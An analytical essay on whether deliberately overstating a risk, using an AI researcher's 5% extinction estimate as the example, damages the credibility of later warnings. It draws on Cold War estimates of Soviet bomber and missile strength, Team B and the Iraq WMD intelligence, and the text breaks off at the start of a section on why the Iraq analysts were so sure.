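# Does exaggerating AI risk for safety's sake damage trust in later warnings?

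## What precautionary exaggeration is and why someone might do it

Precautionary exaggeration is the practice of stating a danger as likelier than one believes it to be, because missing the danger would do more harm than a false alarm. People who warn about rare disasters, such as floods, epidemics or enemy attacks, have reason to consider it. But listeners who have heard one inflated warning may not believe the next, even if that danger is real.

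For example, an AI researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. That is an ordinary view in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers estimated this probability in a 2023 survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The researcher is about to address a committee of legislators, suspects that they will hear "5%" as "probably fine", and considers saying 30%. Nobody on the committee could show that 30% is false, and some people sincerely give higher estimates. The self-selected audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% before the event began. The questions are whether saying 30% would make the researcher's later warnings less believable and, if so, whether the exaggeration could still be worth it.

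### Four things people call crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy lies that a wolf is attacking the flock. The villagers run to help, but after two or three false alarms they ignore him on the day a wolf does come. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, points out in an essay on how often a sensible person should cry wolf that people now use "crying wolf" more loosely, for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. This looser usage covers four acts that should be judged differently.

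Suppose the researcher says 5%, believes 5%, and no catastrophe comes. The warning is a false alarm, meaning that the event did not follow, but the researcher has made no error, because someone who says 5% expects nothing to happen nineteen times out of twenty. We can fairly expect such a speaker to be calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 5% on a hundred occasions, about five of the events should occur. One occasion gives almost no evidence of calibration either way, which is why Grace wants people to collect long track records of warners' predictions and score them.

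A worst-case estimate describes the most that a hazard or an adversary could do, rather than what it will probably do. Engineers and military planners need such estimates, and an estimate labeled as a worst case is honest. Presenting one as a forecast is misleading. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be telling the literal truth by saying "AI could wipe us out within ten years", but a legislator who hears this may still think it likely.

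An overestimate can also be sincere. A researcher who has misread the evidence may believe a risk is 30% when the evidence supports 5%. Listeners have good reason to trust that researcher's estimates less in future, though nobody has deceived them.

Precautionary exaggeration, in the strict sense, means deliberately overstating a risk to avoid failing to act on a serious danger. An example is a researcher who believes a risk is 5% but says 30% for that reason. A company that plays up its product's dangers to impress investors has a different motive, so the term doesn't apply. Threat inflation is a broader term for presenting a threat as greater than the evidence supports, whatever the motive, and it includes honest mistakes. Deliberate overstatement is most often disguised as a worst-case estimate that isn't labeled as one, which lets speakers lead others to believe something they don't believe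 themselves, without saying anything false.

All four can look alike to listeners, who hear the warning and see that nothing happened but do not know what the speaker believed.

### When a small probability is worth acting on

The reasoning behind precautionary exaggeration starts with sound arithmetic. Suppose protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. Without protection, the average loss is 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of the loss, so protecting is cheaper when *p* is above 1%. In general, protection is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of protecting and *L* is the preventable loss. That ratio is the cost-loss threshold. At a probability of exactly 1%, responding to a hundred alarms costs 100 and on average prevents one loss of 100, so it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms for each true one. Grace similarly argues that if losing a flock of sheep is a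 hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, the village should put up with 99 wasted trips.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated when the boy in the fable should raise the alarm. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600, so he should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding when about two in three were.

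The figure of 99 is a maximum, because someone who warns at a 1% chance will also warn at 20% and 60%, and more of those warnings will come true. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Roulston and Smith's formula gives a false alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by the event) of about half. The 1% threshold also assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 2%.

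Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes should accept more false alarms than someone trying to minimize average losses. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should raise the alarm on 8% of hazard-free days to minimize average losses, but on 23% of them to minimize losses in an unusually bad month.

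All this depends on people continuing to respond to warnings. Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, retold the fable of the boy who cried wolf with an honest boy. He shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and everyone comes, finds nothing and calls him an alarmist. The next day he shouts the same and only some come. On the third day nobody does, and the wolf eats them all. Woods blames the villagers, and statistically that is right. If the chance of a wolf really is 5% each day, two days without one will happen about 90% of the time, so the villagers had learned almost nothing about the boy's reliability.

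Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of warnings that arming Ukraine might provoke a nuclear strike. A listener starts out undecided between two theories, one in which each new weapon carries a 2% risk and one in which the risk is zero. After three weapons and no strike, the listener's confidence in the 2% theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. The same calculation gives 46% for a warner who says 5% each time and 26% for one who says 30%. So a rational audience loses little trust in someone who honestly warns of a small risk, but quickly loses trust in someone who exaggerates it. This holds for dangers that recur, with a clear moment at which each alarm has failed. The AI researcher's 5% has no date attached, so uneventful years count against it far more weakly.

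### The case for exaggerating

The case for exaggeration rests mostly on the possibility that real audiences are not rational in this way. Many people take no precautions against a risk once its probability falls below their personal level of concern, and then neglect how bad the consequences would be, according to *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, which draws on research into natural disasters. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) report in *High impact low probability events*, a review of work on rare disasters, that people often either overestimate such events or dismiss them entirely. If the legislators' level of concern is 10%, a witness who says 5% will have no effect, while one who says 30% will get a hearing. This premise is uncertain, though, because in at least one laboratory experiment on insurance, participants bought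 more cover against the rarer event when the expected loss was held constant.

The other main argument for exaggerating is that extinction is final. Everyone survives a false alarm, but after human extinction there would be no later warnings to save credibility for. Someone who reasons this way can grant that exaggeration damages trust and reply that preventing extinction justifies the loss.

An exaggerator might add that honest people are under pressure to stay silent. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found people reluctant to warn of unlikely, large-scale risks for fear of blame if nothing happened. In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus. They rated how likely they were to warn society on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.56 if their names would be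 public and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. If many people who believe the risk is 5% say nothing, the public hears too little about it, and publicly claiming 30% could seem like a correction. But the studies are evidence for making it safer to say 5%, and they give no reason to think that a false number would make up for the silence.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that the researcher does not need the larger number. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a philosopher's paper on AI and public argument about risk, defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable level of species-threatening risk. A 5% risk is half a million times that. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers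 of modern AI, uses an even smaller figure than 5%. He told an interviewer that for catastrophes such as extinction, "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). The principle can be pushed too far, since it would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were large enough. Price answers that expert estimates for AI are very far from tiny.

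Still, a 5% risk is enough reason to act only if protection would sacrifice little compared with the loss it prevents. Suppose the legislators think that slowing AI down would forgo medicines and income worth a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Their threshold for acting is then 10%, and an honest 5% gives them no reason to act. Telling them 30% would work, but by leading them to a decision that their own view of the sacrifice rules out. If listeners handle probabilities well, saying 30% changes their decision only when their threshold lies between the speaker's real estimate and the stated one, as it does here. Benevolent exaggeration therefore needs listeners who handle small probabilities badly.

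Exaggerating the risk also counts the stakes twice. The researcher raises the probability because the loss would be enormous, and legislators then multiply the raised probability by that same loss. If the loss is 100, a 5% risk justifies spending up to 5 on a complete cure, and a 30% risk justifies spending up to 30. A legislature that believes the researcher could therefore spend 20 on a remedy worth 5. Others who rely on the figure are misled too. If ten researchers all believe 5% and three of them say 30%, anyone who averages their testimony gets 12.5%. Roulston and Smith similarly conclude that weather forecasters who issue only probabilities should report their best estimates and leave users to weigh the costs.

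Exaggeration is also deceptive, and the deception may be discovered. Connor Leahy and a co-author who signs as Gabe, both worried about AI catastrophe, ask whether one should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chance of doom. They answer yes, partly because political manoeuvring has more side effects than its practitioners expect, and partly because each lie makes lying more acceptable to the people nearby. Their claim is partly moral and partly empirical, so someone who rejects the moral part can still ask whether the side effects are real.

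The climate scientist Stephen Schneider's experience suggests that suspicion of exaggeration can do harm on its own. In a 1989 magazine interview he described a "double ethical bind": scientists owe the public every doubt and caveat, but to win support for action "we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements". He ended by hoping that one could be both honest and effective. Critics quoted the passage for years without that ending, and the economist Julian Simon even attributed to him a sentence about "stretching the truth" that he had never spoken. Schneider (1996) protested that he had always opposed exaggeration. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publishing at several levels of detail, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them.

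Another honest way to get people to take a small risk seriously is to state it over a longer period. A 1% annual risk of flooding is also a risk of roughly 10% over ten years, and people took the ten-year figure more seriously in experiments by Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther, which Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* describes. It is also unclear whether frightening people is the best way to get them to act. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, raised the possibility in 2019 that some scientists play down worst cases because they think only hope gets the public to act.

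### What evidence would settle it

Credibility and compliance both matter here, and a warning can have one without the other. Credibility is how much listeners change their beliefs because a particular source has spoken. Compliance is whether they take the protective action the warning calls for. For example, a family may fully believe a flood warning but stay home because it has no car.

In Roulston and Smith's model of compliance, if a share *q* of listeners act on a warning, the average saving is *q*(*pL* − *C*). With a 5% risk (*p*), a loss (*L*) of 100 and a cost (*C*) of 1, full compliance saves 4. If saying the risk is 30% raises compliance from 40% to 60%, the exaggeration saves another 0.8. But if it is discovered and compliance with later warnings of the same size falls by ten percentage points, each of those warnings saves 0.4 less. Two of them cancel the gain, and a third produces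 a net loss. The argument from finality is also weaker here, because on the researcher's own estimate there is a 95% chance that this danger never arrives and that the later warnings matter.

The numbers in that example are invented, and the dispute is over the real ones. The case for exaggerating depends on people doing much more when told the risk is 30% than when told it is 5%, and more than they would if the honest 5% were well explained. The case against it depends on false alarms reducing credibility, and on people complying less as a result. That case would be stronger if listeners lost more trust after an exaggerated 30% warning than after an honest 5% warning that came to nothing, and weaker if they lost the same amount after both, since honest warners would then be hurt just as much. Laboratory experiments and records of weather warnings offer evidence on how people respond. Historical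 cases can show how often exaggeration comes to light and what follows, and the best are those where archives preserve both what officials privately believed and what they told the public.

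## American estimates of Soviet strength, 1955 to 1976

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies estimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had and how many it would build. In the 1950s they twice projected far more than the Soviets went on to build, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". The government has since declassified many of the estimates, so historians can compare what officials believed, what Congress and the public heard, and what the Soviets actually had.

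Most of the figures come from National Intelligence Estimates. These are joint judgments by the CIA, the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent.

### The bomber gap

At an air show in July 1955, the Soviets flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog about nuclear weapons. Western military attachés counted the planes. American analysts used that display and the floor space of Soviet bomber factories to project that the Soviets would have about 500 bombers by 1961, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

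In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no sign of the Bison, the new Soviet heavy bomber. The CANDE Museum's *Metz, France* reports that this evidence allowed the White House to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s.

The forecasts took longer to fall. President Eisenhower's son John, who worked on the White House staff, compared two of them in his *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1957 the agencies projected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, and a year later they projected 100 to 200. An analyst who was sure that Moscow wanted a large fleet could accept the 1956 photographs as evidence of what the Soviets had that summer and still forecast a large fleet four years later.

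### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. CIA economists had meanwhile shown that Soviet factories could not be producing anywhere near 500 bombers. Kaplan says many analysts then decided that Moscow must be building 500 missiles instead.

The fear was that if the Soviets had several hundred ICBMs by 1961, while the United States had a few dozen and still relied mainly on bombers, a Soviet surprise attack might destroy most American forces on the ground. In late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Estimates of the actual number in 1960 range from two to four.

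By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their figures. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared that month's estimate with the true numbers, in a history that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Date | Launchers the Soviets had | Joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
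| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For the first two years, the Air Force's estimate was no higher than the other agencies'. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that every agency on the board that approved it thought the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 missiles by mid-1961. The agencies disagreed about later years, and the dispute was over Soviet intentions. The majority thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and to strike first if war seemed imminent. The head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority and would keep building until it achieved it.

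The agencies then searched for the missiles. A working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites, confirmed only the already known test range, and rated four others as possible. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that reconnaissance was missing the evidence. Later in 1960 it estimated that the Soviets would have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy estimated about 50 and the CIA's estimate fell in between.

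The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that very few missiles were operational. In September the agencies sharply cut their estimate. The American Prospect reports that a 1961 estimate listed four Soviet ICBMs, all on low alert, when the United States had 185.

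Soviet deception had helped the error persist. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. The historian John Prados told the Kennedy Library panel that Khrushchev also had a spy, an American colonel with access to the intelligence estimates, who could tell him what Washington believed.

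### What the Soviets could do and what they would do

Before 1960, the agencies mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviets could deploy if they tried. Politicians and journalists compared this worst-case estimate with the number of missiles the United States planned to build, and called the difference a gap. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy encouraged this by telling Congress that the Soviets "could" soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

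In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", and that for the first time the agencies were estimating what the Soviets would probably do. He said the new figures showed no missile gap.

Many senators suspected a trick. A week later Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate Democratic leader, opened a hearing with the CIA director, Allen Dulles, by demanding to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered that the evidence had changed too. Expert advisers had expected the Soviets to run 20 to 30 more missile tests by July 1959 but had counted only 15 by late August, which suggested a steady program rather than a crash effort. Parkinson and Potter call the hearing the roughest of the controversy and write that the senators' skepticism influenced the next several estimates.

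Worst-case estimates caused a problem unrelated to false alarms. After years of figures for how strong the Soviet Union could possibly be, a more realistic figure looked like an attempt to hide the danger.

After the question changed, the new "probable" estimates in the table above were still 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. The agencies had based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. They assumed that a country that kept testing a missile would deploy it in large numbers, and did not know that Moscow had decided to deploy few of its unwieldy first model.

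British intelligence had much the same raw material, but its estimates of Soviet ICBMs in these years were more accurate than the American ones, so the evidence alone does not explain the higher American figures. The difference came largely from what analysts on each side assumed about the Soviets. British estimates of Soviet medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, however, were mostly poor.

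### Caution, budgets and votes

Kaplan told the panel that the Air Force had a vested interest in high numbers, since more Soviet missiles meant it needed more missiles and bombers of its own. The estimates partly support him. In 1960 the Air Force had the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. But in February of that year the State Department, which didn't buy missiles, also favored the high end of the range for mid-1961. A large Soviet threat would also have strengthened the Navy's case for Polaris, the submarine missile it was developing, which would survive a surprise attack.

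Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, rejected the Air Force's figures but insisted in a WGBH television interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the service had made its estimates in good faith. Officers who spent their careers preparing for a Soviet attack could sincerely interpret thin evidence in the way that suited their service.

Electoral politics also mattered. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1958 Senate campaign and then of his presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association quotes a postmortem which found that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him, though it adds that the agencies had given him figures they later lowered. Kennedy also made a precautionary argument. The evidence was uncertain, he said, and "I want us to err on the side of security". Nobody can now tell how far he believed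 this and how far it was convenient, because the argument also helped his campaign.

Some overestimates came from assumptions about the Soviets rather than from caution or self-interest. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) recounts the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that analysts often filled gaps in their knowledge with what he called "the American analogue". Forecasts that the Soviets would produce 500 missiles a year were based on what the American economy could do. Kaplan adds that even CIA analysts hesitated to say that the Soviets might have only a dozen missiles, because almost everyone in intelligence believed that Moscow was seeking the ability to disarm the United States, and so small a force did not fit that belief.

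The missile gap estimates greatly inflated the Soviet threat, but they show little sign of precautionary exaggeration in the strict sense. The agencies were cautious in choosing to ask how much the Soviets could build.

### McNamara's margin of safety

McNamara's planning is the clearest case of inflating estimates for safety's sake, because he openly explained what he was doing and why. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, from September 1967, he said that American planners had to be conservative in estimating both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions, and that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". Pentagon planners called this the greater-than-expected threat.

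McNamara explained in the interview that a missile he ordered in 1962 would be ready five to seven years later, so he had to guess how large the Soviet force would be by then. He ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles based on what he called the "most probable worst case" rather than the most probable figure. Carl Kaysen, an adviser on the White House staff, thought that around 400 would be enough, and McNamara conceded that Kaysen might have been right. The Air Force's chief wanted 3,000, and a general at Strategic Air Command had asked for 10,000.

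McNamara then added a second margin. To deter an attack, the United States had to be able to do "unacceptable" damage in return, and he set that level far above what he believed would deter the Soviets. As a result, he said, the country bought "a much larger force than we needed for deterrence". By 1967 it had 1,000 Minutemen, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. More than 2,200 weapons were on alert, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

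Each safety margin may have been sensible on its own, since preparing for even a very unlikely threat is worthwhile if being caught short could mean national destruction. But successive margins multiply. If an analyst raises a figure by half to be safe and a planner, perhaps unaware of this, raises it by half again, the result is 2.25 times the original.

Unlike the AI researcher who says the risk is 30% while believing it is 5%, McNamara made his real estimate public. In the same 1967 speech he said that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States with a first strike, then or in the foreseeable future, and that it was probably not even trying to. He allowed for uncertainty by planning a larger force, without overstating the danger. Anyone who thought the extra forces were too expensive could argue against them.

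### Were the estimates of the 1960s too low?

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American estimates of Soviet missile forces during the 1960s had usually been too low. His finding embarrassed critics of defense spending, who had long blamed the arms race on inflated estimates. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, cites Wohlstetter for the view that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs.

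Government papers from the time support Wohlstetter on the main point. In one *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected the Soviets to have 600 to 700 ICBM launchers in fiscal year 1968, up from the agencies' 1965 estimate of 514 to 582. Another of his draft memoranda to Johnson gives a new range reaching 1,100, up from the 500 to 800 that the agencies had expected a year earlier for mid-1970. President Nixon later reported in *The strategic balance* that the Soviet Union had approached American numbers in the late 1960s and in some categories passed them.

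Analysts humiliated by the missile gap may have become afraid of overstating the threat again and shaded their figures downward. If so, exaggeration did its worst damage inside the agencies, by making them slow to report a real danger. The timing fits this explanation, but several others fit at least as well.

The simplest explanation for the low estimates comes from the change that Gates announced. Estimates of the most an enemy could build will nearly always be too high, while estimates of what it will probably build should be too low about half the time, even if the forecaster has no fear of embarrassment. This alone would not explain a run of low estimates, but the errors in successive years were not independent, because one wrong assumption about Soviet policy would make all the estimates wrong.

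*The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* argues that the Johnson administration wanted to limit military spending to pay for its social programs. McNamara based his strategy on the convenient assumption that the Soviets would not try to match American numbers, because they already had enough missiles to destroy the United States in return. Their build-up then came as a surprise. On this account, budget interests again influenced the estimates, this time by lowering them.

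The estimates may also have been reasonable when the agencies made them. Prados distinguished between what intelligence agencies can know, such as the number of missiles in place, and what nobody can know, such as a decision that a foreign government has not yet made. By the mid-1960s the agencies could count launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show Soviet plans.

To show that the agencies overcorrected, a historian would need evidence that analysts held back for fear of repeating the missile gap, such as a memo or a draft with a higher figure crossed out. A historian could not establish this from the size of the errors. The agencies also raised their range of estimates sharply within a year, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were afraid to sound alarmed.

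### Team B

Some of the government's outside advisers thought the agencies were still playing down the Soviet threat. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved an experiment on behalf of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Government analysts, known as Team A, would write the usual estimate, while outsiders with access to the same secret data would write their own. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known outside panel, which covered Soviet objectives. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran of Cold War policy, and the young Paul Wolfowitz.

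The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) reprints the panel's main conclusions. The panel wrote that past estimates had consistently underestimated the "intensity, scope, and implicit threat" of Soviet programs. It blamed "mirror-imaging", meaning that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought as they did and so also saw nuclear war as mutual suicide. Team B held that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win such a war, and that a threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

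The panel's task was to find out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. The panel also said that it had looked at what the Soviets were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success". It stated both limits openly, and they make its report closer to a lawyer's brief than to a forecast. Parts of the argument reached the press without these caveats.

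Several of the panel's claims were wrong. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) notes that the panel thought the Soviets would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they had 235. The panel also described the Soviet economy as large and growing when it was decaying. It made a more serious error about submarine detection. It had no hard evidence that the Soviets could find submarines without using sound, and suggested that this lack of evidence might mean they had deployed such a system in secret. A failed search should make a system's existence somewhat less likely, unless the search had no chance of finding it. Treating the failure as support for the claim makes it impossible for any evidence to count against it.

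Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official, compared the lopsided exercise to a high-school football team playing the Washington Redskins, with middle-level analysts facing ridicule from Pipes and Nitze. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted the idea of outside review and found some of the panel's criticisms valid, but objected that the panel's members came from only one segment of opinion. The committee also regretted the leaks, which had put secret details into the newspapers in a "garbled and one-sided form", and said it could not establish who was responsible.

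The panel's defenders say its diagnosis was more valuable than its numbers. The National Institute for Public Policy credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American judgments of adversaries. This view has some merit. The "American analogue" that Freedman blamed for the missile gap was also a kind of mirror-imaging. Mirror-imaging produced estimates that were too high in the 1950s, when analysts assumed the Soviet economy worked like the American one, and may have helped produce estimates that were too low in the 1960s, when they assumed the Soviets viewed nuclear war as Americans did.

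### What happened to trust

Presidents and their advisers came to distrust alarming estimates, at least from the sources that had misled them. In a secretly recorded Oval Office conversation, McNamara told Kennedy that the missile gap was a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic" people in the Pentagon. He said such people were still there, and he did not want to give them "any foundation for creating another myth". Kennedy joked that he had been one of the patriotic and misguided himself, and in 1963 he asked for a study of how the myth had arisen.

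By contrast, Bird and Bird write that the CIA's work in correcting the bomber and missile gaps led the government to widen the agency's role in military intelligence, which the armed services had previously kept largely to themselves. This is the best evidence in the episode that exaggeration harms the exaggerator, because it compares two sources judging the same threat at the same time. But the CIA's own figures had also been far too high, and it gained because it was less wrong than its rival and supplied the photographs that settled the matter.

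Officials' weapons purchases did not track their beliefs about Soviet strength. McNamara knew within weeks of taking office that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, yet he still bought 1,000 Minutemen, partly to keep a margin of safety. He also recalled constant pressure from Congress to buy more. In the terms used earlier, the Air Force lost credibility with McNamara, but compliance with its warnings, measured by new missiles, fell much less.

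Congress was often suspicious of the lower estimates. The CIA began to reduce its count of Soviet Bison bombers in November 1956 without revealing that the new figures came from the U-2, and the controversy continued. Dulles's lower figures met the same suspicion in 1960. When McNamara let slip to reporters in early 1961 that any missile gap was in America's favor, Republicans, perhaps jokingly, called for a rerun of the election. They were attacking Kennedy for having exaggerated the gap, but there is no record that this did him lasting harm.

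Journalists cited the missile gap to cast doubt on later warnings. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* described the fear that the Soviets would overtake the United States in warheads as an updated version of the worry of 1960. But its stated objection was that neither side could know what the other intended to build, which is a sound point whether or not earlier warnings had been false. An essay in The New York Review of Books on the arms talks of the 1970s relied much more on the record of past warnings. It told readers that to understand the opponents of an agreement, they must first understand how wrong those people had been. It also said that government experts had usually overestimated the danger, which leaves out the underestimates of the 1960s.

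Officials warned more generally, in a strategic study from about 1969 that the National Security Archive has published, that intelligence estimates had "not proven fully reliable in the past". By then the agencies had both overestimated and underestimated Soviet strength, so the missile gap cannot be the only reason for the warning. Low estimates also damaged trust. Team B based its case on a list of occasions, some going back to the early 1960s, when the agencies had supposedly understated the Soviet threat.

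It is hard to say how much any of this owed to exaggeration, because there is no comparison case in which the agencies got the missile count right. By 1976 the CIA had also been through congressional hearings on its botched covert operations, and that alone could explain why politicians wanted outsiders to check its work. We cannot measure from a case history how much more weight a warning in 1976 would have carried if the missile gap had never happened. We can establish who knew what, when they knew it and what they said next, and rule out some claims, such as that the Air Force simply invented its figures against everyone else's judgment.

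The record counts against the strongest form of the cry-wolf argument, that a badly misled public stops listening. Fifteen years after the claim of a missile gap collapsed, alarming projections were influential again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections of the 1970s gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, at a time when the American ICBM force had about 2,200. Team B's mistakes did not discredit it among its admirers either. Mitchell records calls for a new Team B in 1990 and 1994, and after the September 2001 attacks the Pentagon set up a cell on the same model to re-examine the intelligence on Iraq.

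## Iraq's weapons and the later warnings about Syria and Ukraine

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorize war, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Almost all its main judgments were wrong. The analysts had missed an Iraqi weapons program once before and were afraid of missing another. Political leaders then spoke with more certainty than the analysts had. When the United States and Britain later warned about Syria and Ukraine, doubters brought up Iraq.

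### What the agencies judged and what leaders said

The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that, if left alone, it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They also wrote in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programs. Most agencies based the nuclear judgment largely on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Energy Department's experts agreed that the tubes suited centrifuges poorly.

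The public version of the US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons was more confident than the secret one. The secret version began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, while the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published the same month, began "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words that the public version left out.

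Vice President Dick Cheney had gone further on August 26, more than a month before the estimate, when he told veterans that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction" (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). The table compares the agencies' judgments, leaders' claims and later investigators' findings. Most of the findings come from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

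| Subject | The agencies' estimate | Leaders' claims | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most agencies thought Iraq was restarting its program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | Cheney: Saddam "has resumed his efforts" | No attempt to restart after 1991 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agent; mobile biological facilities | Cheney: "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | No substantial chemical stockpile; no biological stockpile or mobile facilities |
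| Terrorism | Low confidence about whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda even in desperation | Bush and Cheney: Saddam was prepared to arm terrorists | Senate committee: the intelligence contradicted this |

The findings on terrorism come from the Senate Intelligence Committee, which in 2008 compared five of leaders' major speeches with the intelligence available at the time. *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008) reports that the committee found support for many of the general claims about weapons, though officials had stated some of them with more certainty than the analysts. The committee said the intelligence contradicted only the claim about arming terrorists. On the nuclear program, a congressional official told the Los Angeles Times (*Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*) that leaders' statements had support but "didn't convey the disagreements" among the agencies.

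Rockefeller (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, was harsher. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, he told the Senate that officials had left out caveats and dissents, and had declassified reports that helped their case while keeping others secret. Four Republican members objected that the majority had refused to examine statements by the Clinton administration, and they added similar claims by Democrats to the record. Those quotations suggest that many politicians sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons, though they do not excuse the omissions.

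The intelligence agencies and the administration also had a chance to correct the error before the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites by the end of February, and reported no evidence of active weapons programs. According to Crail's sources, apparently nobody in either the agencies or the administration reassessed the October estimate, which predated the inspections.

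### Why the analysts were so sure

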